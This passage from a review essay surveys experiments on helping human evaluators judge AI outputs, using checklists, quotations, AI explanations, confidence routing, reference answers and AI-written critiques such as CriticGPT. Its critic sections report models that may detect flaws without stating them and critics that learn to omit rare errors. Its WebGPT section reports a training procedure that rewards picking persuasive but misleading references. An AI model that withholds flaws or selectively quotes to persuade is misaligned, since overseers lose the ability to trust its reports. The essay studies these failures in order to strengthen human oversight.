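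Taking both flaws together, reviewers given no mention of security found 8 and missed 58, while the other three groups found 127 and missed 107. The share of flaws found rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half. Braz and colleagues summarise this as an eightfold increase in the probability of finding a flaw, but the eightfold figure is an odds ratio. The odds of finding a flaw rose from 0.14 to 1.19, a factor of a little more than eight.

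Neither checklist added a statistically significant gain over the request alone. For the weak algorithm, the tailored checklist did 7 percentage points better than the plain request. With 41 people in each group, the uncertainty runs from roughly 13 points worse to 28 points better, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. For the data leak, there was no sign of a benefit.

The experiment did not measure two possible drawbacks of asking reviewers to look for security problems. Its analysis counted the planted flaws that people found but not the false alarms they raised, and a reviewer who expects security problems may well report more that don't exist. When Fox and colleagues told an AI judge to check for completeness, false alarms rose along with detections. The request might also draw attention away from other kinds of defect. The researchers had tried to remove every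 other problem from the code, so the experiment could not test for this.

### Do the items matter, or only the attention?

Participants' comments afterwards suggest why such a short instruction had such a large effect. Among those who had been told nothing about security and missed the data leak, the most common explanation was that they had been concentrating on something else. One had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Such participants may have known enough to spot the leak if they had been looking for security problems.

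Braz and colleagues describe a study by Naiakshina and others in which 40 computer science students had to program a way to store passwords. None of the 20 students whose instructions didn't mention security stored the passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 who were asked for a secure solution achieved at least some protection. In an earlier code-review experiment by Braz and others, many developers who had missed a common flaw found it once they were told that the code contained one. Evaluators don't get such a strong hint in practice, but the result shows that those developers had the knowledge to find the flaw.

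Attention alone is also not always enough. Among the people who missed the weak algorithm despite having a checklist, most of those who gave a reason said they lacked the knowledge. One had considered the algorithm during the review and judged it a good choice. A checklist item about whether the algorithm is strong enough does not help a reviewer who wrongly believes that it is.

Checklist items should help most with considerations that reviewers would recognise but wouldn't think of unprompted, even with the right topic in mind. For example, one participant didn't notice that the code logged private data until a checklist item prompted them to look again, and another remembered the problem with MD5 when they read the checklist. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 found it helpful, although ten said they could have found the flaws without it.

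The choice of flaws probably kept this group small. Both flaws belong to one of the ten best-known classes of risk for web applications, and two security engineers who tried the task spotted both before reading the checklist. Anyone who knew much about security and was thinking about it would probably consider them. The result is therefore weak evidence about obscure considerations, which a checklist would most need to supply.

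In the medicine example, asking the evaluator to "check that this is safe for the patient" might be enough to remind them of the kidney warning, since doctors and pharmacists often think about kidneys. It seems less likely to prompt them to consider whether the patient will take the painkiller once or every day for months. A checklist item such as "How long will the patient take this?" would raise that question directly, but only if the checklist's author had thought of it.

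### Students with a checklist, test results or a model solution

*Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists* (Strickroth, 2026) compared three kinds of support for reviewing code in an introductory programming course at LMU Munich. First-semester students reviewed each other's homework, and in each round they were randomly given automated test results, a correct program written by the teachers, a checklist, or no support. The checklists mixed general items, such as whether the code was well formatted, with task-specific items, such as whether the program's checks of book numbers covered all cases.

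The analysis covers 622 reviews by 168 students. For 566 of them, tests could establish whether the program really worked:

| Support | Faulty programs recognised | Working programs wrongly marked down | Median time for all reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33% | 7% | 169 seconds |
| Test results | 38% | 2% | 231 seconds |
| Model solution | 30% | 11% | 269 seconds |
| Checklist | 45% | 11% | 286 seconds |

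The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The checklist's lead is also less secure than it looks in the table, because the tasks weren't spread evenly. About half of the 566 reviews came from an early exercise on counting letters, in which nobody had a checklist. The checklist's 45% therefore comes from different programs than most of the figures it is compared with, and the defects in those programs may have been easier or harder to see.

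Surprisingly, students given a model solution recognised no more faulty programs than students without support, and they spent about 100 seconds longer on a typical review. They also recognised only 7 of 21 programs with syntax errors, which stop a program from running at all, compared with 11 of 16 for students without support, though these numbers are small. Strickroth suggests that the model solution may overload beginners or draw their attention to the overall structure of a program and away from details and unusual cases. A model solution also doesn't show where faulty programs tend to go wrong, and a program can resemble it closely and still fail.

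Students still liked the model solution best. Of the 23 who answered when asked which single aid they would keep, ten chose the model solution, four the test results and three the checklist, and six couldn't decide. Several said the model solution made them more certain, but the confidence students reported during the reviews was about the same in every condition. It was also close to the top of the scale, even though they approved about two thirds of the faulty programs. The teacher couldn't have used the students' preferences or confidence to tell which aid worked.

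The test results came close to giving students the answer, since the same tests later decided whether a program counted as correct. In the exercise where the results covered behaviour as well as syntax, students still passed 60% of the faulty programs. They may have misread the results, distrusted them or decided that the programs were good enough. An aid can show an evaluator a flaw, but the evaluator still has to accept that it is a flaw and take it into account in the score.

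Some students downloaded the program, which allowed them to run it. In these 35 reviews, students recognised 71% of the faulty programs, compared with 32% in the other reviews. Students chose whether to download the program, and keener students may both download more files and review better. Still, the difference is much larger than any between the four kinds of support, and it fits the reasoning behind the tester's scenario, that people find more problems when they have to do something with the work besides read it.

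### From code to prose answers

The effect of directing reviewers' attention is the finding most likely to carry over to human evaluations. An evaluator who rates an answer for how helpful it sounds is much like a developer who reviews code for readability, and asking for a separate judgment of safety takes almost no extra effort. The limit set by reviewers' knowledge should carry over too. Telling evaluators to think about safety helps little if they don't know that the painkiller can harm weak kidneys, though an item that names the kidneys could prompt them to check a handbook.

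These results are harder to extrapolate to omissions. Both flaws in the security experiment were visible in the code, which contained the name MD5 and the line that wrote to the log. The Osaka experiment included omissions among its types of defect, but its comparisons don't show how often students found them. A checklist item may help more with omissions than it did with the security flaws, because it names what the text doesn't mention. For example, a reviewer who is asked "Is there a warning about kidney disease?" can look for the word "kidney" instead of searching for an unknown gap.

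But a checklist item that specific fits very few answers. The 27 questions about C apply to nearly any program in that language, because every program has variables, comparisons and loops. Answers to everyday questions have much less in common. A list that covers both a question about painkillers and one about a rental contract has to be so general ("Does the answer mention important risks?") that it does little more than direct evaluators' attention. This is one reason to write a separate rubric for each question, although that takes much more work.

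Reviewers of code can also check their suspicions in ways that reviewers of prose can't. A specification describes what the program should do, and a test can show that the program doesn't do it. There is no similar document that lists the warnings the medicine answer needs.

The tester's scenario may be the most useful technique to borrow, although these experiments tested it only on software. An evaluator could invent three people who might have asked about the painkiller: one with a headache today, one with daily back pain and one with weak kidneys. By following the answer as each person, the evaluator would find that the second takes too much for months and the third gets no warning, even without a list that mentions either problem. This is easier in software because an operation has defined inputs, and the tester only has to vary them. A question about two medicines doesn't identify duration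 as an input, so the evaluator would find the problem with the doses only if one of the invented patients happened to take the painkiller every day.

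## Experiments with search results, quotations and reference answers

A code reviewer can compare a program with its specification. Evaluators of prose have three partial substitutes for a specification. A reference answer is a good answer written in advance. It shows what an answer should contain, so it can directly expose an omission. Search lets evaluators look things up, but they have to know what to look for. Selected quotations are passages that a person or an AI system has picked out of the search results. They save the evaluator most of the searching, but whoever or whatever selects them decides what the evaluator sees.

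For the medicine answer, a pharmacist's reference answer would include the kidney warning, a search would lead to the handbook page on the painkiller, and a quotation would be the one line on that page that contradicts the false sentence.

### Answers that bring their own quotations

Two early question-answering systems attached quotations to their answers so that people could judge the answers more easily. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a simple text-based web browser. The model could save extracts from pages as it browsed, and it then wrote an answer based on them. Labelers compared two answers to the same question, and most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Labelers only had to judge whether each claim was "supported", meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common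 knowledge. They didn't have to do any research of their own.

The full procedure was still slow. For each answer, labelers read the references, rated how trustworthy they were, and assessed how well each claim was supported and how relevant it was to the question. They then compared the two answers on several points and gave an overall verdict. A comparison took about 10 minutes, so the 21,548 comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours. For most of the project, labelers could skip everything except the overall verdict in nine out of ten comparisons, and training used only that verdict.

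Nakano and colleagues argued that labelers can judge whether sources support a claim more easily than whether the claim is true, and that they are more likely to agree about support. Their labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, but measuring how much the references helped would require a comparison with labelers who judged the same answers without them.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) limited the evidence to a single quotation. Their DeepMind system, GopherCite, could copy only exact text from the source when quoting, so it could not invent a quotation. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

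These raters did pay attention to the quotations. The researchers paired correct answers from an existing set of questions with different passages. Raters accepted 83.5% of the pairs as both plausible and supported when the passage was the paragraph that an annotator had picked as containing the answer, but only 3.5% when it was a random sentence from the same article.

### What a quotation cannot show

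An answer can be supported by its quotation and still be false. Menick and colleagues had people rate GopherCite's answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters who saw each answer with its quotation judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When raters instead saw the same answers without quotations, next to TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.2% truthful and informative. Many answers can therefore be judged supported without being judged truthful and informative. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the quotations and reference answers alone, because raters answered different questions in the two evaluations.

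In one example, GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, and it quoted a page about the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true. The quotation format also favoured the false answer, because few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a true answer would have had nothing to quote.

Selective quoting is harder to notice. Suppose the chatbot supports its false sentence about blood pressure with a quotation from a small trial in healthy young adults. The quotation is genuine and fits the claim, but an evaluator who sees nothing else cannot know that larger trials found a rise in blood pressure. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards models for picking references that labelers will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Both groups suggested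 debate as a remedy, with a second agent looking for quotations against the claim.

The source may also be poor. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned. Menick and colleagues considered using a list of trusted sites but thought it unworkable, because even good sources contain errors and no list would cover every topic. Citations can also make a wrong answer seem authoritative. Nakano and colleagues expected that people might rely on WebGPT too much for this reason.

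Some true statements can't be supported by any short quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which one could show only by checking every president's occupations. A short quotation also can't show that an answer leaves out nothing important.

WebGPT's instructions may even have encouraged omissions. Labelers were supposed to consider first whether an answer contained unsupported information, then whether it answered the core question, and only then whether it added other helpful information. With that order, an answer that gave the kidney warning without a source could lose to one that omitted the warning.

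### Passages against explanations

A developer can have a language model read the passages and explain what they imply, instead of showing people the passages themselves. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches with 80 people recruited online. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool each other with statements based on Wikipedia.

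The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. The second saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the third saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs, including its verdict. The fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The fifth saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

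People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Passages raised this to 73% and explanations to 74%, and explanations were much quicker to use, at 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. On these figures, explanations look like the better aid. But ChatGPT's verdicts were right for only 78% of the claims, and the picture changes when the results are separated by whether its verdict was right:

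| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who saw ChatGPT's explanations over-relied on them. When ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people without the explanations, and worse than they would have done by guessing. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and simply trusted it. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on the others, so they don't seem to have become suspicious.

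Seeing both sides removed the over-reliance, but also much of the benefit of a correct explanation. ChatGPT could write a persuasive case for a false claim by inventing a detail, and some people believed it. Adding the passages to the explanation didn't reliably solve the problem, although people took 2.7 minutes per claim and so probably read them. The figures for wrong explanations are based on only about 70 judgments per group, and the model was GPT-3.5, which is far behind current systems. A later experiment with many more sentences found much the same pattern.

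### Ten versions of the same help

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-check help a human evaluator. The researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence stated that certain elements act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

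The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into its factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence for or against each claim.
3. It selected the most relevant quotations, word for word.
4. It explained what the quotations implied about each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

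The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on every sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors. They took the most common verdict among the remaining runs as the AI's verdict and the share of those runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. For example, if 24 of the 40 remaining runs produced the verdict "accurate", the AI's verdict would be "accurate" with 60% confidence. Verdicts with higher confidence were more often correct.

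The AI was right about 87.7% of all the sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. The main analysis of the aids focused on these sentences because human judgment could add the most there.

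Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, then judged sentences under different conditions. One group had no help. Another saw the assistant's search results, and a third saw those results and the selected quotations. Six groups saw different combinations that included the assistant's reasoning, verdicts or confidence. The last group saw two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

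Only the search results with quotations produced a statistically significant improvement over no help. The table compares this version with no help and with a fuller version:

| What evaluators saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

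(The last figure follows from the other two in its row and the AI's accuracy. One caption in the paper puts accuracy without help at 69.3%, but the appendix says 67.3%, which is the figure that fits the breakdown. The gain from quotations is then six percentage points instead of four.)

Evaluators who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well where the AI was right and badly where it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Quotations helped where the AI was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. The AI may have found good evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, in which case evaluators who saw only the evidence could still reach the right one.

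Adding a confidence score didn't prevent over-reliance, even though the score was low for all 280 sentences and the researchers had repeatedly warned participants that the information could be misleading. In a further experiment, the researchers promised participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their judgments were correct. Where the AI was wrong, evaluators who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than evaluators without help.

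Unselected search results raised accuracy only to 68.7%, and people took longer with them than with any other version. The two opposed fact-checks produced the lowest accuracy, 64.9%, although this wasn't significantly below accuracy without help. They caused no over-reliance, but they didn't help when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues point out that the assistant wasn't trained to argue for a chosen side, and that this group had twice as much text to read as any other, so many people may have ignored it. The format also didn't allow rebuttals, so this is a weak test of debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it.

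The evidence that the quotations help is only moderately strong. The p-value for their overall benefit was 0.023, the smallest of nine comparisons with the same baseline, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The result is more believable because Si and colleagues found a similar pattern with different people, claims and models. Neither experiment suggests that showing people evidence makes evaluation faster than unaided judgment. In the DeepMind experiment, every form of help increased the time people spent on each sentence.

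### Routing by confidence

The DeepMind researchers also tested a way to direct human effort to where it is most useful. The system accepts the AI's verdict on a sentence if the AI's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise sends the sentence to people. With the threshold at 62%, people judge 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 15%.

| Who judges | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Approximate number of errors |
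| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 236 |
| AI, with unaided people on the 280 | 89.3% | 205 |
| AI, with people who see quotations on the 280 | 91.3% | 167 |

Both versions with routing use a majority vote of several people. The whole gain comes from the sentences that people judge, since the AI's verdicts on the other 1,638 stay the same. The AI was wrong about roughly 125 of those, so no person checked about three quarters of the 167 remaining errors. If the AI makes the same mistake in all 50 runs, its verdict gets high confidence and no person checks it.

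The researchers chose the threshold and measured accuracy on the same sentences, which makes the result look slightly better than it would on new sentences. The exact threshold didn't matter much, though, since a range of thresholds up to about 74% beat the AI alone.

Their results also suggest when it makes sense to show people a verdict. Suppose the AI is right about a share p of the sentences, and evaluators behave as they did in the experiment. Their expected accuracy is then

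- with quotations: 0.793p + 0.640(1 − p)
- with reasoning and verdicts as well: 0.86p + 0.45(1 − p).

The second is higher only if p is above about 74%, but above about 76% the AI alone is more accurate than evaluators who see its reasoning and verdicts. Showing people the verdict is therefore the best choice only when p is between about 74% and 76%. If the AI is often wrong, people should see the evidence without the verdict, and if it is usually right, a developer who cares only about accuracy would do better to accept its verdict without asking them.

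This calculation is rough because it applies rates from 280 difficult sentences to sentences that may be easier. In the figures from Si and colleagues, explanations overtake passages at about 70%, which is reasonably close. A newer model would probably be right more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so there would be fewer sentences on which people could do better than the model.

### When evaluators have had practice

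The 91.3% figure needs a further qualification because many of the evaluators behind it may have had practice. To get enough judgments for a majority vote, the researchers reran the version with quotations and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. The unaided evaluators behind the 89.3% figure were judging in the first wave.

In a third wave, individuals from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% in the third. Experience raised accuracy about as much as quotations had earlier.

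With these evaluators, quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Routing reached 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw quotations. The complete fact-check, which included reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Routing reached only 88.9% with people who saw it.

So perhaps half of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% came from practice, but this is only a guess, because the number of judgments per sentence also differed between the waves. The people who kept coming back may also have been better evaluators from the start, and some had done similar tasks for other teams.

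For expensive evaluations, it hardly matters which explanation is right. Developers choose skilled evaluators for these and often keep them for a long time, so they are more like the third wave than the first. A skilled fact-checker can probably find much the same quotations alone and would gain little from receiving them. A developer who tests an aid on new recruits could therefore easily overestimate how much it helps the evaluators who will use it, or miss that it harms them.

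The experiment mostly used sentences that a member of the public could check with a search engine, so it doesn't show whether quotations would help skilled evaluators with harder material. A specialist who checks a drug interaction outside their own field may be in much the same position as the novices.

### Reference answers and valid alternatives

Evaluators can compare a whole response with a reference answer, rather than checking one claim as they would with a search result. This helps them find omissions but is risky when there is more than one good answer. If the pharmacist's reference answer recommends asking a doctor before combining the two medicines, an evaluator might mark down an answer that recommends a different painkiller, even if that advice is equally safe.

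Some human evaluations of machine translation ask people to compare a translation with a reference translation, so that judges don't need to know the original language. Because almost any sentence has several good translations, researchers have worried for years that this may bias judges toward the particular reference they see. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) credits Fomicheva and Specia (2016) and Ma and colleagues (2017) with raising the question. According to *REBEAL* (2026), Ma and colleagues found that annotators who saw a poor reference were more biased and agreed less with each other.

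This bias could affect what researchers conclude about AI systems. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) examines a 2019 competition in which some systems appeared to translate as well as people. For German to English, judges scored translations against a reference translation. The reference couldn't be scored against itself, so a second human translation represented human performance. Judges may have marked this second translation down just because it differed from the first, which would have made the machines look better.

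Few recent experiments measure the effect on human evaluators. In one of them, Strickroth's code-review experiment, students recognised no more faulty programs with a model solution than without one. Most of the newer evidence concerns language models as graders. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compares how models marked students' answers without a solution, with a correct one, and with a deliberately false one. With the false solution, the models sometimes gave correct answers almost no marks because the answers differed from it, but they could still rank the students fairly well.

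The same kind of experiment shows that references are useful. *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) removed the reference solution from an automatic marking system, and GPT-5.2 became less accurate and much too generous. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that a weaker judge with good human-written references agreed better with human annotators than a stronger judge with model-written ones. People may not defer to a reference as readily as language models do, but they seem unlikely to be immune, since they over-relied on explanations even after warnings.

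Reference answers are also wrong more often than one might expect. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use online tools, annotators reviewed 750 results and found the reference answer fully correct in only 79% of cases. Marking the agents' final answers against these references would have unfairly penalised about one task in five. Even two respectable references can produce different scores. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) describes scoring identical outputs against the reference supplied with the data and then against a reviewer's version. The score for one set of outputs dropped from 91.6 to 86.7 points, and in Hindi the difference was 7.6 points.

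One way to reduce the problem is to add valid alternatives to the marking standard as graders find them. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how teaching assistants marked a university exam using a model solution with a detailed allocation of points. For each problem, the instructor and the assistant marked about the first twenty solutions together and logged valid alternative methods and unusual cases. Whenever the assistant met a new one, the two discussed it and added it to the log. Later solutions were therefore marked against a standard that included several correct methods.

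Evaluators of AI answers could keep a similar log, but it helps most when many people answer the same question, as in that exam, where hundreds of students solved each problem. A question about two particular medicines may come up only once, so the first evaluator has to recognise a valid alternative without precedent. The log also depends on somebody noticing that an unexpected answer might be right. An evaluator who trusts the reference too much would reject the answer without raising it for discussion.

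### One true sentence and a complete answer

Jain and colleagues showed participants the full answer but had them rate only one selected sentence, because it was easier to establish the correct label for a sentence than for a whole answer. The claims in the experiment by Si and colleagues were just as short. These experiments therefore measure how well people recognise false statements, not how often they notice omissions.

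The difference matters if a developer combines the ratings into a score. Suppose the medicine answer has 20 sentences and one is false. An evaluator who checks each sentence with good quotations finds the false one, and the answer scores 95%. If the chatbot deletes that sentence, the answer scores 100%, even though it still omits the kidney warning. If the chatbot then added the warning but made a small mistake in it, the score would go down. Training on such a score would favour short answers that say only what is easy to support.

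Search could help evaluators notice omissions if they started from the user's question, before reading the answer. In both experiments, the search started from a statement the evaluator had already seen, and the chatbot's omission provides no such statement. An evaluator who first searches for the two medicines may well find a page that mentions kidneys, and would then notice that the answer doesn't. The page may also list a lower maximum dose for long-term use, a problem the evaluator might never have thought to look for.

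Selected quotations could make evaluators less likely to discover considerations that an answer omits. If the assistant extracts only the line about blood pressure, the evaluator never sees the paragraph about kidneys beneath it. Selection made quotations more useful than raw search results for checking a sentence, but it could make them less useful for checking coverage. Researchers could test this by deliberately leaving considerations out of answers, then giving one group of evaluators whole pages and another group only the quotations.

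## Experiments with critiques written by AI

A quotation helps an evaluator check a statement already in the answer, while a critique can also point out something missing, such as the kidney warning. Researchers had proposed using a separate critic because it has no incentive to hide flaws. That argument doesn't establish that people find more flaws with a critic's help, which was first tested on a large scale in 2022.

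### Eight critiques beside a summary

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model at OpenAI to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a text. In one example, the question was about the setting of a story that takes place inside the video game Minecraft. The summary described a medieval kingdom without mentioning the game, and the critique pointed out the omission.

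In the main experiment, labelers received a passage, a question and a summary, and listed every flaw they could think of. In half of the conditions, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, and could adopt one with a click and then edit it. The summaries were written by the model, by a person doing an honest job, or by the same person trying to mislead. Each misleading summary contained a flaw that was meant to be serious but hard to spot, and its writer recorded what the flaw was.

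Labelers listed about 50% more flaws when they had critiques. This increase proves little by itself, because people who are handed eight complaints may accept bad ones. The misleading summaries allow a better check, because each had a planted flaw. Labelers found that flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 18-point gain is about two and a half times its standard error. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged the labelers' other complaints, and considered 71% of them valid when labelers had critiques and 73% when they didn't.

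The share of complaints that were valid barely changed, but the number of invalid complaints rose. Labelers made 0.96 valid complaints per summary with critiques and 0.62 without. Combined with the valid shares, this implies about 0.39 invalid complaints per summary with critiques and 0.23 without. Labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws, in a task that takes at most about ten minutes.

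Most of the model's critiques were about missing content, and this kind of complaint increased the most. This is some of the most direct evidence that an aid can help people notice omissions. However, the missing content was always in the passage, so the model could find it by comparing two texts. The kidney warning is in neither the user's question nor the chatbot's answer, so a critic would have to know about it already or look it up. Most of the additional complaints were minor, although labelers also reported more flaws that were major or critical.

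Labelers relied heavily on the list. They adopted about as many model critiques as unaided labelers found flaws. If assisted labelers listed 50% more flaws in total, they must have written only about half as many complaints of their own as unaided labelers did. Some of this drop is harmless, since nobody needs to write a complaint that is already on the list. The researchers had also told labelers to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which probably made the critiques more useful than they would be to someone who read it all.

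An earlier trial compared different numbers of critiques:

| Critiques shown | Flaws listed per summary | Time per summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.74 | 6.3 minutes |
| Four | 1.06 | 5.8 minutes |
| Eight | 1.31 | 6.3 minutes |

The second four critiques added nearly as much as the first four, so eight was probably not the useful limit.

Results were weaker when labelers chose the better of two answers, the judgment RLHF most often uses. Saunders and colleagues compared individual choices with the pooled judgment of five unaided people. Critiques written by people made the choices more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. This comparison may understate the benefit, because a labeler who noticed a flaw that all five people had missed would be counted as wrong.

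### Flaws a model detects but does not state

If a critic doesn't mention kidneys, the evaluator can't tell whether the critic failed to detect the gap or detected it and wrote about something else. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure the difference by training one model both to judge whether an answer contains any flaw and to write a critique. If the model does better at the first task, it may have information about flaws that people don't get from its critiques.

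To compare the two abilities, they had the model write two answers to the same question and picked the better one in two ways. The first used the model's yes-or-no score. In the second, the model criticised each answer, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and they picked the answer with the less severe flaw. The gap is the difference in quality between the answers picked by the score and those picked by critiques.

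For summaries, choosing answers by the score worked better than choosing them with the critiques, and the gap was about the same size for small and large models. Showing the person eight critiques of each answer helped, but still seemed to work less well than using the score. Among artificial tasks with known solutions, the score did better on a logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension questions.

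The gap can reflect more than unstated flaws. A model might recognise the style of a labeler whose summaries are usually poor, and give a low score without detecting any particular flaw. Critiques have their own advantage, because a person checks them and the model can therefore suggest flaws it is unsure about.

Later evidence shows that critiques can also reveal flaws that a yes-or-no score misses. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict whether a program contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, models trained to write critiques still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a model to give a yes-or-no score is not enough to reveal every flaw it can detect.

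An evaluator therefore can't treat a good score or the absence of a critique as proof that an answer is sound. A low score with no convincing critique is still useful, because it suggests that the evaluator should keep looking for flaws.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, moved from summaries to code and from imitation to reinforcement learning. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a model of the GPT-4 family. It receives a request and ChatGPT's answer, usually a short Python program, and writes comments that each refer to a quoted part of the answer. They trained it as follows:

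1. A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written and inserted subtle bugs.
2. The contractor described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.
3. The same contractor compared four critiques of the damaged program: three by language models and one made from the contractor's own descriptions. They rated whether each critique included the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall.
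4. The researchers fitted a reward model to the overall ratings and used it to train the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.

The planted bugs made the critiques easier to judge. A contractor who reads an obscure complaint about an unfamiliar program may not be able to tell whether it is right, and may not notice what the critique leaves out. After planting a bug, the contractor knows at least one thing that a good critique must mention. Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in a comparison that used GPT-4 instead of human raters.

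The method also has a drawback. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critic for medical answers could have the same problem. If the pharmacists who planted its training errors mostly changed doses, it might become very good at spotting wrong doses but learn to ignore errors in how long the patient takes the medicine. A checklist compiled from past defects has a similar weakness, but an evaluator can read it and see that duration is missing.

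CriticGPT could also report omissions in this format by quoting a nearby line, since missing text can't be quoted. In one sample, it quoted the line that decrypts a message and commented that the program never converts the result back to ordinary text. Similarly, a critic of the medicine answer could quote the sentence that says the two tablets are safe together and add that this may not hold for people with weak kidneys.

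### Longer critiques and invented bugs

A critique with more comments is more likely to mention any given bug, but also to include a petty or false complaint. McAleese and colleagues found that the models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. They added a search procedure so that they could adjust this balance without retraining the critic.

The procedure forces the critic to start by quoting part of the program, then samples four versions of the critique. The reward model selects the best two, and the critic extends each of them in four ways, again starting with a quotation. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates. The system picks the one with the highest value of

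reward score + *w* × number of highlighted passages,

where *w* is a length weight that the developer chooses. Suppose one critique has a reward score of 2.0 and highlights two passages, while another has a score of 1.4 and highlights five. With *w* = 0.1, the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With *w* = 0.3, the long one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. The weights in the experiments produced critiques with averages of two to five highlighted passages, and the standard version of CriticGPT had about four.

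The researchers did not know which setting would lead to the best human judgments. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of training data at each setting and compare the resulting models, which was too expensive.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, approach the same trade-off through costs. They describe a later OpenAI code reviewer and give a formula for the value of reporting a possible bug:

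*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that catching a real bug saves an hour of work, that checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and that a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage. Reporting a possible bug is then worthwhile if it has more than a 21% chance of being real. For a small flaw that would take only 6 minutes to fix later, the chance has to be above 94%.

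Trębacz and colleagues let their reviewer miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. For automatic checks during training, they prefer to catch as many errors as possible and accept more false alarms. An expensive evaluation falls between these two cases. The evaluator is paid to check each complaint and can't switch the critic off, but false complaints still take time and some will affect the score. Missing a flaw is especially harmful because the evaluation may be the standard for judging a cheap proxy. The critic should therefore probably report more doubtful flaws than a tool for everyday programming would.

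### People, critics and teams

The contractors who wrote critiques in the CriticGPT experiments reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the programs, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the human reviews were short, then because the contractors didn't know particular programming libraries well enough, and then because the bugs were difficult. They think some people could outperform the models, but these contractors were typical of those who produced ChatGPT's training data.

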